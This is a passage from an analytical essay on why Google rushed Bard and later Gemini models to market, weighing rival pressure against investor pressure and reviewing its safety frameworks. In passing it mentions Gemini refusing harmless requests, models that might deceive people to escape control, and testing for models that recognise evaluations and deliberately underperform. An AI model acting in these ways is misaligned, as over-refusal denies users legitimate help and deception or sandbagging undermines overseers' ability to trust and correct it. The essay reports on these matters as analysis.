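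None of this has visibly driven people away. Google said in 2024 that overviews made users more satisfied, and in 2025 that its total number of searches was still growing. These are the company's own claims, and people may keep searching out of habit, but a collapse in trust would be hard to hide. Pichai and Dean had feared that wrong answers would damage Google's reputation. Users may be worse off if that reputation stays intact and they keep trusting a results page that has become less reliable in places.

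### Did Google make other companies hurry?

In January 2023 The New York Times described an internal Google presentation that included a fast-track release review called the Green Lane and a plan to "recalibrate" the level of risk the company would accept. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, replied on Twitter that "recalibrate" obviously meant "increase", and promised that OpenAI would accept less risk as its models became more powerful. Altman was right about the word, but he was poorly placed to complain, because OpenAI's launch of ChatGPT had prompted the change and he gave up nothing by asking a competitor to be careful.

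Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, gave a similar but more sympathetic account when he left Google in May 2023. He told the Times that Google had been a "proper steward" of the technology until the previous year, and had begun to race only when Microsoft added a chatbot to Bing and threatened Google's main business. He added on Twitter that Google had acted very responsibly. If Hinton was right, Google's restraint was real but lasted only until a competitor released a comparable product.

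To show that Google then made the race worse, one would need evidence that a rival cut its safety work because of Google. GPT-4 came out a week before Bard, but it isn't such evidence, because OpenAI had finished training it in August 2022. GPT-4o, from May 2024, is a better candidate. The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI executives wanted to present it before Google's annual conference and gave safety staff nine days to test it. OpenAI presented it on 13 May, one day before Google's event, and denied cutting corners. If the Journal's unnamed sources were right, Altman had broken his promise within 16 months, and OpenAI had set its deadline by a Google event.

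One case isn't enough to show how much Google sped up the whole industry. Anthropic released its chatbot Claude in the same month as Bard, and Meta was developing models too, so OpenAI would have had competitors anyway. But few of them had Google's money, researchers and computing power, so Google's decision to compete probably affected how long OpenAI felt able to wait.

Defenders of early release argue that secrecy would not have stopped companies from building more powerful models, and that outsiders would have learned of the faults later. This is a good argument for letting outsiders test a model early, but a much weaker one for opening it to everyone at once, since Google could have given researchers access to LaMDA and had refused for years to do so.

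### Release practice from 2023 to 2025

Google had a formal review process by October 2023. Google DeepMind, which Google had formed that April by merging DeepMind with its other main AI research group, described the process in its *2023 UK AI Safety Summit Response* (2023). It included an ethics review before launch, a council of senior Google executives for novel and high-risk cases, and a second council inside the laboratory that recommended whether a project should go ahead. Google released the image generator about three months after this response. The reviews either missed its fault or did not prevent the launch.

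Google also reorganised its safety staff. Wired reported in January 2024 that Google had broken up the Responsible Innovation group, which assessed products against the AI Principles, and moved most of its members to the trust and safety department. According to Bloomberg, Google cut fewer than ten jobs from a trust and safety team of about 250 that March, while colleagues were working around the clock on Gemini's problems. Google DeepMind had meanwhile created a new organisation for AI safety and alignment, the work of making models act as their developers intend. These reports suggest that the emphasis was moving from reviewing products to studying the dangers of more powerful models, but they don't show whether the total number of people working on safety rose or fell.

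On February 4, 2025, Google removed from its AI Principles the list of uses it would not pursue, which had included weapons and surveillance that violates international norms. Demis Hassabis, then head of Google DeepMind, and Manyika attributed the revision partly to global competition for leadership in AI. The revised principles still required Google to weigh benefits against risks, but they no longer set fixed limits. The change had little direct connection to chatbots.

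On the same day, Google DeepMind published a stricter version of its rules for the most advanced models. Semafor's *Google releases new AI safety framework* (2025) reported that the new rules included techniques against models that might deceive people to escape their control.

Later that month, Brin wrote to the Gemini researchers that "the final race to AGI" (AI that matches people at most intellectual work) "is afoot", and recommended a 60-hour week. In the full text, which The Verge published as *Google’s cofounder tells AI staff to stop ‘building nanny products’*, he complained that Google's products were "overrun with filters and punts of various kinds" (punts are replies that avoid the question) and said Google should trust its users.

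The memo is weaker evidence of reduced caution than its most famous phrase suggests. Brin objected to refusals, not to testing. Raghavan had admitted a year earlier that Gemini refused harmless requests, and such refusals protect nobody. But Brin did not distinguish useless filters from useful ones, and researchers will probably find it harder to argue for a new filter after receiving such a message from a founder with a quarter of the votes.

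Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 before publishing its model card, the document in which a developer describes a model's testing and limits. A six-page card followed about three weeks later, and a fuller one at the end of April. In August, 60 British lawmakers accused Google of breaking a promise it had made at the 2024 AI summit in Seoul to be open about how it tests for severe risks. Google replied that it was keeping its commitments.

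Google said the card was missing because the release was "experimental". It had also called Bard an "early experiment" when NewsGuard's results came out. The label is an honest warning to users, but it causes trouble when safety duties begin only at full release. Millions of people can use an experimental version, and safety documents published after the experiment ends come too late to inform the decision to start it.

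### The Frontier Safety Framework and Gemini 4

The Frontier Safety Framework, which Google DeepMind updated in 2025, is its procedure for dealing with severe risks from its most powerful models. Google DeepMind published the first version in May 2024 and the current one, 3.1, in April 2026. The framework is based on "critical capability levels", which describe abilities, such as substantial help with a cyberattack, that could lead to severe harm if Google added no protection. Google tests whether a model is approaching a level, then decides what protection it needs and whether the remaining risk is acceptable. Version 3.1 added "tracked capability levels" in some areas, according to an update to the announcement of the previous version (Google DeepMind, 2025).

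An outside assessment, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, welcomed these new levels and a higher standard of security against insiders and well-funded criminals. It found the governance section thin and criticised the framework for relying on Google's own judgment. That reliance is a serious weakness when the company is under pressure to launch, because Google's own employees decide whether a risk is acceptable and Google gains if they accept it.

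Google now publishes far more about its tests. Its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) runs to more than 90 pages and covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, manipulation and loss of control, with independent testing in several of these areas. It also examines whether the model recognises tests and deliberately does badly in them. Google found no significant acceleration of AI research as a whole, although models were automating parts of it.

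It is less clear that the order of events has improved. Google presented Argon on 30 September 2026, and *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) described the model's safety work on 13 October. For its next model, Google left a gap between announcement and general access. It announced Carbon on 28 October (Kavukcuoglu, 2026, *Gemini 4 Carbon*) and opened it to developers, businesses and consumers on 10 November (Kavukcuoglu, 2026, *Gemini 4 Carbon is now available*). Two weeks could allow for more testing, but a company may also need that time to prepare its computers or publicity.

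Independent graders have put Google in the middle of a weak field. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risks, asks a panel of experts to grade the main developers. The panel gave Google DeepMind a C− in July 2025 and a C that December, when Anthropic and OpenAI each received a C+. It relies heavily on what companies disclose, so publishing documents late counts against a developer even if its private testing was thorough. Both grades came long before the Argon report.

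Google's caution has therefore returned mainly in a different form. The company kept Meena and LaMDA from the public because they might write something false, biased or offensive. Its most elaborate checks are now for disasters that LaMDA was far too weak to cause. The Frontier Safety Framework does not cover false, biased or offensive output. Other policies do, but since 2023 Google has generally released products with such faults and corrected them afterwards.

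### Hassabis and the call to slow down

In July 2026, some Google staff were among more than 1,100 employees of AI companies who asked the American government for ways to let the whole industry slow down (Stan, 2026, *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*). On 12 September Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, published an essay calling on companies to pace development of their most advanced models. Hassabis wrote that evening that the details needed work but "the direction is correct" (Berkowitz, 2026, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*).

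Hassabis no longer ran Google's AI laboratory day to day. *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role* (Nolan, 2026) reported that he had stepped down as chief executive in August, in a reorganisation that followed delayed models and several prominent departures. He remained chair of Google DeepMind and was Alphabet's chief scientist, so his statements were influential, but they did not commit Google to a schedule.

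On 29 September the leading laboratories signed a voluntary agreement at the White House to police themselves. Google presented Argon the next day. On 30 November Hassabis went further and endorsed a British proposal for a global pact to keep humans in control of AI. By then, eleven weeks had passed since Amodei's essay with no new law and no real enforcement, according to *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026).

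Hassabis can sincerely support a common limit while Google keeps launching, because rivals may overtake a company that waits alone, and a rule that binds everyone removes that fear. But his past warnings have been a poor guide to what Google would do. In January 2023 he told Time magazine that people should take great care with powerful AI, and Google announced Bard within a month. In September, David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. Anthropic has since postponed training its next model by six weeks. A similar delay at Google, for safety rather than performance, would be much stronger evidence of renewed caution than another endorsement of a common limit.

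## Was it investors or rivals that drove Google to launch?

In March 2023 two members of Google's Responsible Innovation group recommended blocking Bard's release, but Google released it anyway, according to a New York Times report that Communications Today also published as *In AI race, Microsoft and Google choose speed over caution*. The report attributed the decision to a race between companies. Fear of investors is another obvious explanation, because Alphabet had lost about $160 billion of market value in two days the month before. If competition alone were enough to explain the release, Google would have hurried just as much even if its shares weren't publicly traded.

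### Four possible motives

Each explanation is a claim about what Google would have done if one thing had been different:

- **Fear for the share price:** with the same rivals and customers, Google would have waited longer if its shares had not been publicly traded.
- **Fear of losing search users and revenue:** Google would have waited longer if ChatGPT and Bing had not threatened its search engine, whatever its shares did.
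- **Loss of staff:** Google would have waited longer if its researchers had not been leaving to build chatbots elsewhere.
- **The wish to ship:** Google would have waited longer if its founders and engineers had been less eager to release the technology.

Staff losses and employees' eagerness to add chat to search can't explain the timing by themselves, because Google had faced both for some time. In roughly the year before January 2023, its researchers left to start Character.AI, Cohere, Adept, Inflection AI and Inworld AI, according to the Washington Post report in The Philadelphia Inquirer. Employees had been sending memos about adding chat to search for years. Google did not make LaMDA generally available during that time, but it changed course within weeks of ChatGPT's launch.

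These pressures may still have contributed, since ChatGPT's success made the engineers' old argument much harder to dismiss. David Ha, who had recently left Google's AI research group, tweeted that Google risked being remembered for training a generation of engineers who deployed the technology at other companies. On 2 March 2023, employees questioned Pichai and Jack Krawczyk, Bard's product lead, about the company's plan for AI and search (Mollman, 2023).

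### Why revenue and the share price are hard to separate

A share price reflects the profits that investors expect, so anything that threatens Google's search revenue also threatens its share price. The analyst Brian Nowak, quoted in TechRadar's *In the wake of ChatGPT, Google is worried it's behind the times*, worried in December 2022 that language models would take market share from Google. A manager could have launched a chatbot either to keep users or to calm Nowak's clients, so the launch alone doesn't show which motive was behind it.

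The two motives lead to different decisions only when managers and investors disagree about what a delay would cost. Call L the loss that managers expect from a delay, M the fall in market value that the delay would cause, and w the weight that managers put on today's share price, as in Stein's model. The managers then act as if the delay cost:

(1 − w) × L + w × M

If M equals L, this comes to L for any w, so caring about the share price changes nothing. But suppose managers think a six-month delay would cost 2% of the company's value, while investors would mark the shares down by 6%. With w at 0.25, the managers act as if the delay cost 3%. If six more months of testing were worth 2.5% of the company's value, they would launch early only because they care about the share price.

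Investors count as a separate cause from rivals only if they would have marked down Google's shares more than a delay warranted. They could easily have done so, because they can't see how good an unreleased chatbot is.

Evidence from three kinds of cases could still separate the two motives: a threat to revenue that managers know about and investors don't, a fall in the share price unrelated to search, and private companies in a similar position. The best evidence would be a document from early 2023, such as board minutes, in which executives gave the share price as a reason for choosing a launch date. No such document has appeared in the press reports or in the court's opinion on Google's search monopoly.

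### The order of events

Google's management began its emergency response to ChatGPT, the "code red", in December 2022. On 2 February 2023 Pichai told investors that the company would release its latest AI "very soon" (Fortune, 2023), and four days later Google announced Bard. All of this happened before Alphabet's share price fell on 8 February, so the fall can't have caused it.

Alphabet's shares lost close to 40% in 2022, mostly before ChatGPT's release. Before that release, Google let only small groups of people try LaMDA in restricted demos. The falling share price was evidently not enough to make Google launch a chatbot. However, investors at the time were worried mainly about advertising, costs and interest rates, so a chatbot would not have looked like a solution.

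The timing of the Bard announcement closely tracked Microsoft's schedule. On 4 January, Search Engine Land's *Alternative facts?* reported that Microsoft planned to add ChatGPT's features to Bing. On 2 February, Microsoft invited one of the site's editors to a briefing on the 7th, which it did not plan to broadcast. Google announced Bard on the 6th, less than a day before the briefing.

Only Google's trusted testers could use Bard when Google announced it, a day before Microsoft's Bing event. The timing looks like a response to a rival, but the announcement gave people tempted by Bing no chatbot to use instead. It could change only what people expected from Google, and those people included investors as well as users, advertisers, phone makers and Google's own staff. If Google had cared only about keeping searchers, it would have gained little by announcing Bard before Microsoft's event rather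 than a week after it.

The February fall could have influenced only what Google did afterwards, mainly in the six weeks before Bard opened to the public. On 10 February an employee working on AI at Google told Fortune (2023) that the company had accelerated its projects and was "trying to respond super quickly". The employee did not attribute this to the fall, and the acceleration may have begun in December. Pichai had already promised to open Bard "in the coming weeks", and Google kept roughly to that schedule. At most, the fall made it harder to postpone the launch when the two reviewers objected in March, which is plausible, but nobody involved has said so.

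### What executives said

The most direct published claim that Google acted to protect its share price is in Wired's 2025 account of how Google caught up with OpenAI, which describes "an apparent attempt to avoid another hit on the stock market". The word "apparent" shows that this is the writers' inference. The claim also leaves open how fear of another fall would affect safety, because a company could try to avoid one by testing more carefully or by launching sooner.

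Kent Walker, Google's top lawyer, came closer to stating the company's reasons in private. After ChatGPT came out, he told the Advanced Technology Review Council, the executives who decided on sensitive AI projects, that Pichai was pushing hard for a release. Jen Gennai, who directed the Responsible Innovation group and was at the meeting, recalled his message as "This is the company priority" in a recording that the Times reviewed. Her account is good evidence of pressure from the top, but in the part that the Times quoted, Walker did not explain why a release was the priority.

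At Google's later trial for monopolising search, the Justice Department argued that the company could have launched generative AI earlier but had held it back to protect its search business (Alba and Nylen, 2023, *Google and the government agree that it hid its AI dominance*). The department's evidence included how quickly Google acted once Microsoft had moved. Raghavan, the head of search, testified that it had been "not quite yet responsible" to give users the technology, because of concerns about "factuality and toxicity".

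Elizabeth Reid, another vice president responsible for search, denied that Google had rushed Bard out to beat Microsoft. "I don't think you can make that conclusion," she said, according to Verdict (2023). She pointed out that Microsoft's announcement also contained errors. This is a poor argument, since Microsoft may have rushed as well. Search Engine Land's editor, who had watched both companies' invitations arrive, did not believe her.

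In these reports neither side blamed investors, but neither had much reason to. The Justice Department needed to show that Google's conduct harmed consumers, for example by delaying a useful technology, and Google wanted to seem careful. Testimony that executives had worried about the share price would have helped neither argument. The surviving documents may also be incomplete, since the US District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion* (2025) mentions that Google failed to preserve certain evidence, although the court did not punish the company for it. The court made no finding about Google's intent, because the law did not require one.

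The trial also produced little testimony that Google feared losing search revenue. According to the opinion, no witness in 2023 said that generative AI posed a near-term threat to search engines. Such testimony would have helped Google by suggesting that it faced real competition. Perhaps executives had become less worried by then, or had never been as worried as "code red" implies.

Google's statements varied with the audience. Alba and Nylen noted that Raghavan's cautious testimony contradicted what the company said almost everywhere else. In the same week, Pichai told investors that Google was "so excited and confident" about AI. *Google engineers went into a ‘panic’* (Gordon, 2023) reports that in April he had told *60 Minutes* he wanted to avoid a race in which people "get caught up in who's first". These differences suggest that Google thought its investors wanted to hear about progress,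 but they don't show that it chose launch dates to please them.

In an autumn 2025 interview quoted in *Sam Altman declares ‘Code Red’ as Google’s Gemini surges* (Goldman, 2025), Pichai said Google would otherwise probably have released its chatbot "maybe a few months down the line". He added that the chatbot still had "a lot of issues" at the time. If he was counting from ChatGPT's release, that is about when Bard came out, and neither rivals nor investors made much difference to the date. If he was counting from Bard's release, something brought the launch forward by a few months. He didn't mention the share price.

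### Samsung and the falls in Alphabet's shares

In March 2023 Google employees learned that Samsung was considering replacing Google with Bing as the default search engine on its devices. The New York Times' *Google Devising Radical Search Changes to Beat Back A.I. Rivals* (2023) described the reaction in internal messages as "panic". The Samsung contract was worth an estimated $3 billion a year in revenue. A similar contract with Apple, worth $20 billion, was due for renewal that year.

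Investors learned that Google might lose Samsung only when the Times published its report on Sunday 16 April. So for several weeks, Google faced a threat to its revenue that could not yet have affected its share price. The company quickly set employees to work on a pitch to keep Samsung. One of them replied, "Wow, okay, that's wild" (Meyer, 2023, *Google's search dominance made it complacent*).

This is some of the best evidence that fear of losing search users was enough to make Google hurry. But it is limited, because writing a sales pitch in a hurry is different from releasing a chatbot too early, and managers could have guessed that investors would eventually hear the news.

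On Monday 17 April Alphabet's shares fell as much as 4% in early trading, while Microsoft's rose 1.7%, according to the Bloomberg report carried by The Edge Singapore. Alphabet's shares closed 2.5% lower, according to Neowin, a loss of roughly $35 billion for a company worth about $1.4 trillion.

A rough calculation suggests that investors were reacting to more than the possible loss of Samsung. Alphabet's market value was about 4.9 times its yearly revenue, so the $3 billion from Samsung would have been worth about $15 billion. That is less than half of what the shares lost, and Samsung had not decided anything. The $23 billion from Samsung and Apple together would have been worth about $113 billion, so the fall is about what one would expect if investors had raised their estimate of the chance of losing both contracts by 30 percentage points. That is a large change for a report about one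 phone maker's internal review, but Google managers who had seen the same news a month earlier had panicked too. This case gives no sign that investors were more alarmed than Google was.

The Wall Street Journal reported on 19 May that Samsung had suspended its review of a switch from Google to Bing, and Alphabet's shares rose more than 1% before the market opened, according to The Korea Times (2023). 9to5Google's *Samsung Galaxy phones no longer considering switch from Google to Bing* (2023) explained that the switch would have applied only to Samsung's own browser app. Tom's Guide's *Samsung Galaxy phones won’t go all in on Bing after all* added that Samsung had worried partly about how the market would see the switch.

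Google had also defended its position in ways unrelated to AI. When Samsung tried to make it easier for users to change the default search engine, Google objected that this would breach their contract, according to another Journal report summarised by SamMobile.

If investors drove Google's launches, the company should have sped up after its shares fell. The table covers the main falls connected with AI.

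| Fall in Alphabet's shares | What Google did next | Change of pace |
|---|---|---|
| 8–9 February 2023, after the Bard demo | Opened Bard on 21 March, as it had promised before the fall | None visible |
| 17 April 2023, after the Samsung report | Previewed AI answers in search in May, as it had reportedly planned | None visible |
| 26 February 2024, after criticism of the image generator | Kept pictures of people switched off until late August | Slower, but the suspension began before the fall |
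| 7 May 2025, after testimony on searches in Apple's browser | Continued with AI Mode, a conversational form of search that Pichai had described in court a week earlier | None visible |
| 16 July 2026, after reports of a Gemini delay | Presented Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September | Unclear |

None of these is a clear case of Google bringing a launch forward because its shares had fallen. But Google doesn't publish its internal schedules, so it could have moved a date by several weeks without outsiders noticing. The table is therefore better evidence against a large effect than against a small one.

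Google's cautious handling of search is more revealing. In February 2023 investors sold the shares when the company gave no date for adding Bard's technology to its search engine. By April more than 160 people were working on new AI features for search, under the name Magi. At the I/O conference in May, Google launched AI features across its products but remained cautious about search, which brought in about 80% of its revenue (Fortune, 2023). In October AI answers were still available only in the United States, India and Japan, to users who had opted in. Google did not show them to all American users until May 2024.

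Google moved quickly with Bard, a separate website without advertising, but slowly with search, which earned the money. This is roughly what a company protecting its revenue would do. If Google had mainly been trying to please investors, it would probably have hurried with search too, because investors wanted to see progress there. However, a preview may have been enough for them, since the shares rose sharply after I/O even though few people could yet use the new search features.

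### Microsoft and Meta

Microsoft, also a publicly traded company, overrode its ethics staff too. About ten months before Bard's release, its ethicists and other employees warned that a planned chatbot could flood Facebook groups with disinformation and weaken critical thinking. Satya Nadella decided in the summer of 2022 that OpenAI's technology was ready and pushed every product team to adopt it. In October Microsoft moved most of its Ethics and Society team to other groups, and in March 2023 it laid off the rest. Natasha Crampton, who oversaw the company's AI policies, said in response that hundreds of employees were still working on ethics.

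Nadella made his decision months before ChatGPT came out, when investors were not yet demanding chatbots. In a March 2023 email, the Microsoft executive Sam Schillace wrote that it would be an "absolutely fatal error" to worry now about problems that Microsoft could fix later. He argued that the first company to introduce a product wins in the long run, and that "sometimes the difference is measured in weeks". Schillace wrote this after Bing's launch and spoke for himself, but his email shows that someone can justify haste by competition alone.

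Meta is the most useful comparison among the listed companies, because its shares fell further than Alphabet's in 2022 but it had no search business to lose. In August 2022 it released a chatbot called BlenderBot. Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist, later said BlenderBot was boring "because it was made safe". In November Meta withdrew Galactica, its scientific writing tool. By January 2023 employees were writing memos urging the company to approve AI products faster. But Meta did not launch its general assistant, Meta AI, until September 2023, six months after Bard.

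Meta had a low share price but moved more slowly than Google. This would suggest that share price was not the main force, except that any of three things could explain Meta's delay: its founder, Mark Zuckerberg, controls most of the votes, its investors in 2022 were mainly demanding lower costs, and the Galactica episode had just embarrassed the company.

### OpenAI and Anthropic

OpenAI was private when it released ChatGPT, so a stock-market fall could not have pushed it to do so. It was still private when it declared its own code red three years later. On 1 December 2025, two weeks after Google released Gemini 3, Sam Altman told employees that it was "a critical time for ChatGPT". He moved staff and money towards improving the chatbot and promised a new model the following week. According to the Axios article *Google creates "code red" scramble for its AI rivals*, leading AI executives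 had all told the news site privately a month earlier that Google was the American rival they feared most.

OpenAI also postponed its plans for advertising, giving up short-term earnings to avoid losing users. This suggests that its main worry was competition rather than impressing investors with this year's revenue.

As a private company, OpenAI had no daily share price, but it still had to persuade investors each time it raised money. Goldman reported that it was counting on raising another $100 billion, and investors asked for that much will look at whether ChatGPT is still ahead. Earlier in 2025, OpenAI had announced a $40 billion investment that valued it at $300 billion. Alphabet did not need to raise money, so in this respect it depended on investors less than OpenAI did.

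Private companies, like listed ones, can hold back a chatbot. Anthropic was private in 2022, when it trained the first version of its chatbot Claude and used it for safety research instead of releasing it. It began offering Claude in March 2023 and said that the gap between Claude and the best public models had narrowed by then. Like Google, Anthropic stopped holding back after others had released similar chatbots.

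In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November 2026, Dario Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. Anthropic was publicly traded by then, and its shares rose 11% that day in a general recovery of AI shares, so the announcement did not visibly hurt them. But postponing the training of a future model is easier than withholding a finished one while customers leave for a rival.

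The table lists what each company did, and whether it was listed and under threat at the time.

| Company and date | Listed on a stock market? | Was a rival threatening its main business? | What it did |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, November 2022 | No | No | Launched ChatGPT |
| Anthropic, 2022 | No | No | Held back Claude |
| Meta, winter of 2022–23 | Yes | No | Withdrew Galactica |
| Microsoft, February 2023 | Yes | No | Launched the new Bing |
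| Google, March 2023 | Yes | Yes | Launched Bard |
| OpenAI, December 2025 | No | Yes | Declared a code red |
| Anthropic, November 2026 | Yes | No | Delayed training |

Two of the four listed companies launched or sped up, and so did two of the three private ones. A stock-market listing was therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for a company to hurry. The two companies whose main business was under threat both hurried, which fits the idea that rivals mattered most.

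Seven cases can't show much more than that. If four of the seven hurried for unrelated reasons, the chance that both threatened companies would be among them is 6 in 21, or 29%. The cases are also not independent, because OpenAI's launch set off Google's, and Google's later success set off OpenAI's code red. Some of the entries are debatable. For example, Anthropic had many strong competitors in November 2026, though none had just overtaken it.

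### How much did investors matter?

The case for investor pressure is stronger than the lack of direct testimony suggests. Bard earned no advertising revenue and cost Google money to run, but it showed investors that Google had the chatbot Pichai had promised them on an earnings call. In hindsight, a delay would probably have cost little search revenue. The court found in 2025 that chatbots had not eliminated the need for search engines. By Google's own tracking, its Gemini chatbot was not diverting searches significantly, and chatbots had taken hardly any of the commercial searches that bring in advertising.

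Bard's early launch can't be what kept most people searching with Google, because so few used Google's chatbot. OpenAI estimated that ChatGPT had about 85% of American chatbot use in December 2024, and Gemini 7%. Pichai told the court in April 2025 that a "big gap" remained between the two, according to Connecticut Public's *In court, CEO Sundar Pichai defends Google against the DOJ's 'extraordinary' proposals* (2025). L, the true cost of waiting, may have been small, while the February fall suggests that M, the cost in market value, was large. Investors can cause an early launch under those conditions.

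But in early 2023 Google's managers couldn't know that chatbots would take so few searches, and the panic over Samsung suggests that they feared much worse. They also had a reason to launch early that applies equally to private companies. Users' reactions help to improve a chatbot, so a company that doesn't release its own gives its rivals an advantage. Mark Riedl, a computing professor at Georgia Tech, said that OpenAI had gained a real advantage from two years of public feedback on its models. Noam Shazeer found that engagement with Character.AI's chatbots rose by more than 30% the first time he used such feedback.

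The case against investor pressure is that Google began to hurry before its shares fell, panicked over Samsung before investors knew, and moved slowly in search although investors wanted speed. OpenAI also behaved in much the same way when it declared a code red, although it had no traded shares. Someone who favors the investor explanation can accept all this and still argue that rivals made Google launch a chatbot in 2023 but investors kept it from waiting until, say, June. In March, Google had to decide whether to postpone Bard after two reviewers had objected, and a little extra pressure could have settled the matter.

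Either pressure might also have been enough without the other. Google might have launched a chatbot because it feared Microsoft, even if investors had not demanded one. It is less believable that investor pressure alone would have led to a launch, because without successful rivals investors would have had little reason to ask for a chatbot, and they had not asked for LaMDA.

Rivals were probably the main cause, and Google would probably have launched a chatbot in 2023 even as a private company. Investors more likely affected how publicly it acted and how firmly it kept to its dates. Their influence is most plausible in Google's announcement on 6 February of a product the public could not use, and in its refusal to postpone Bard in March. Even there, the evidence is circumstantial, and a wish to upstage Microsoft explains the February date at least as well.
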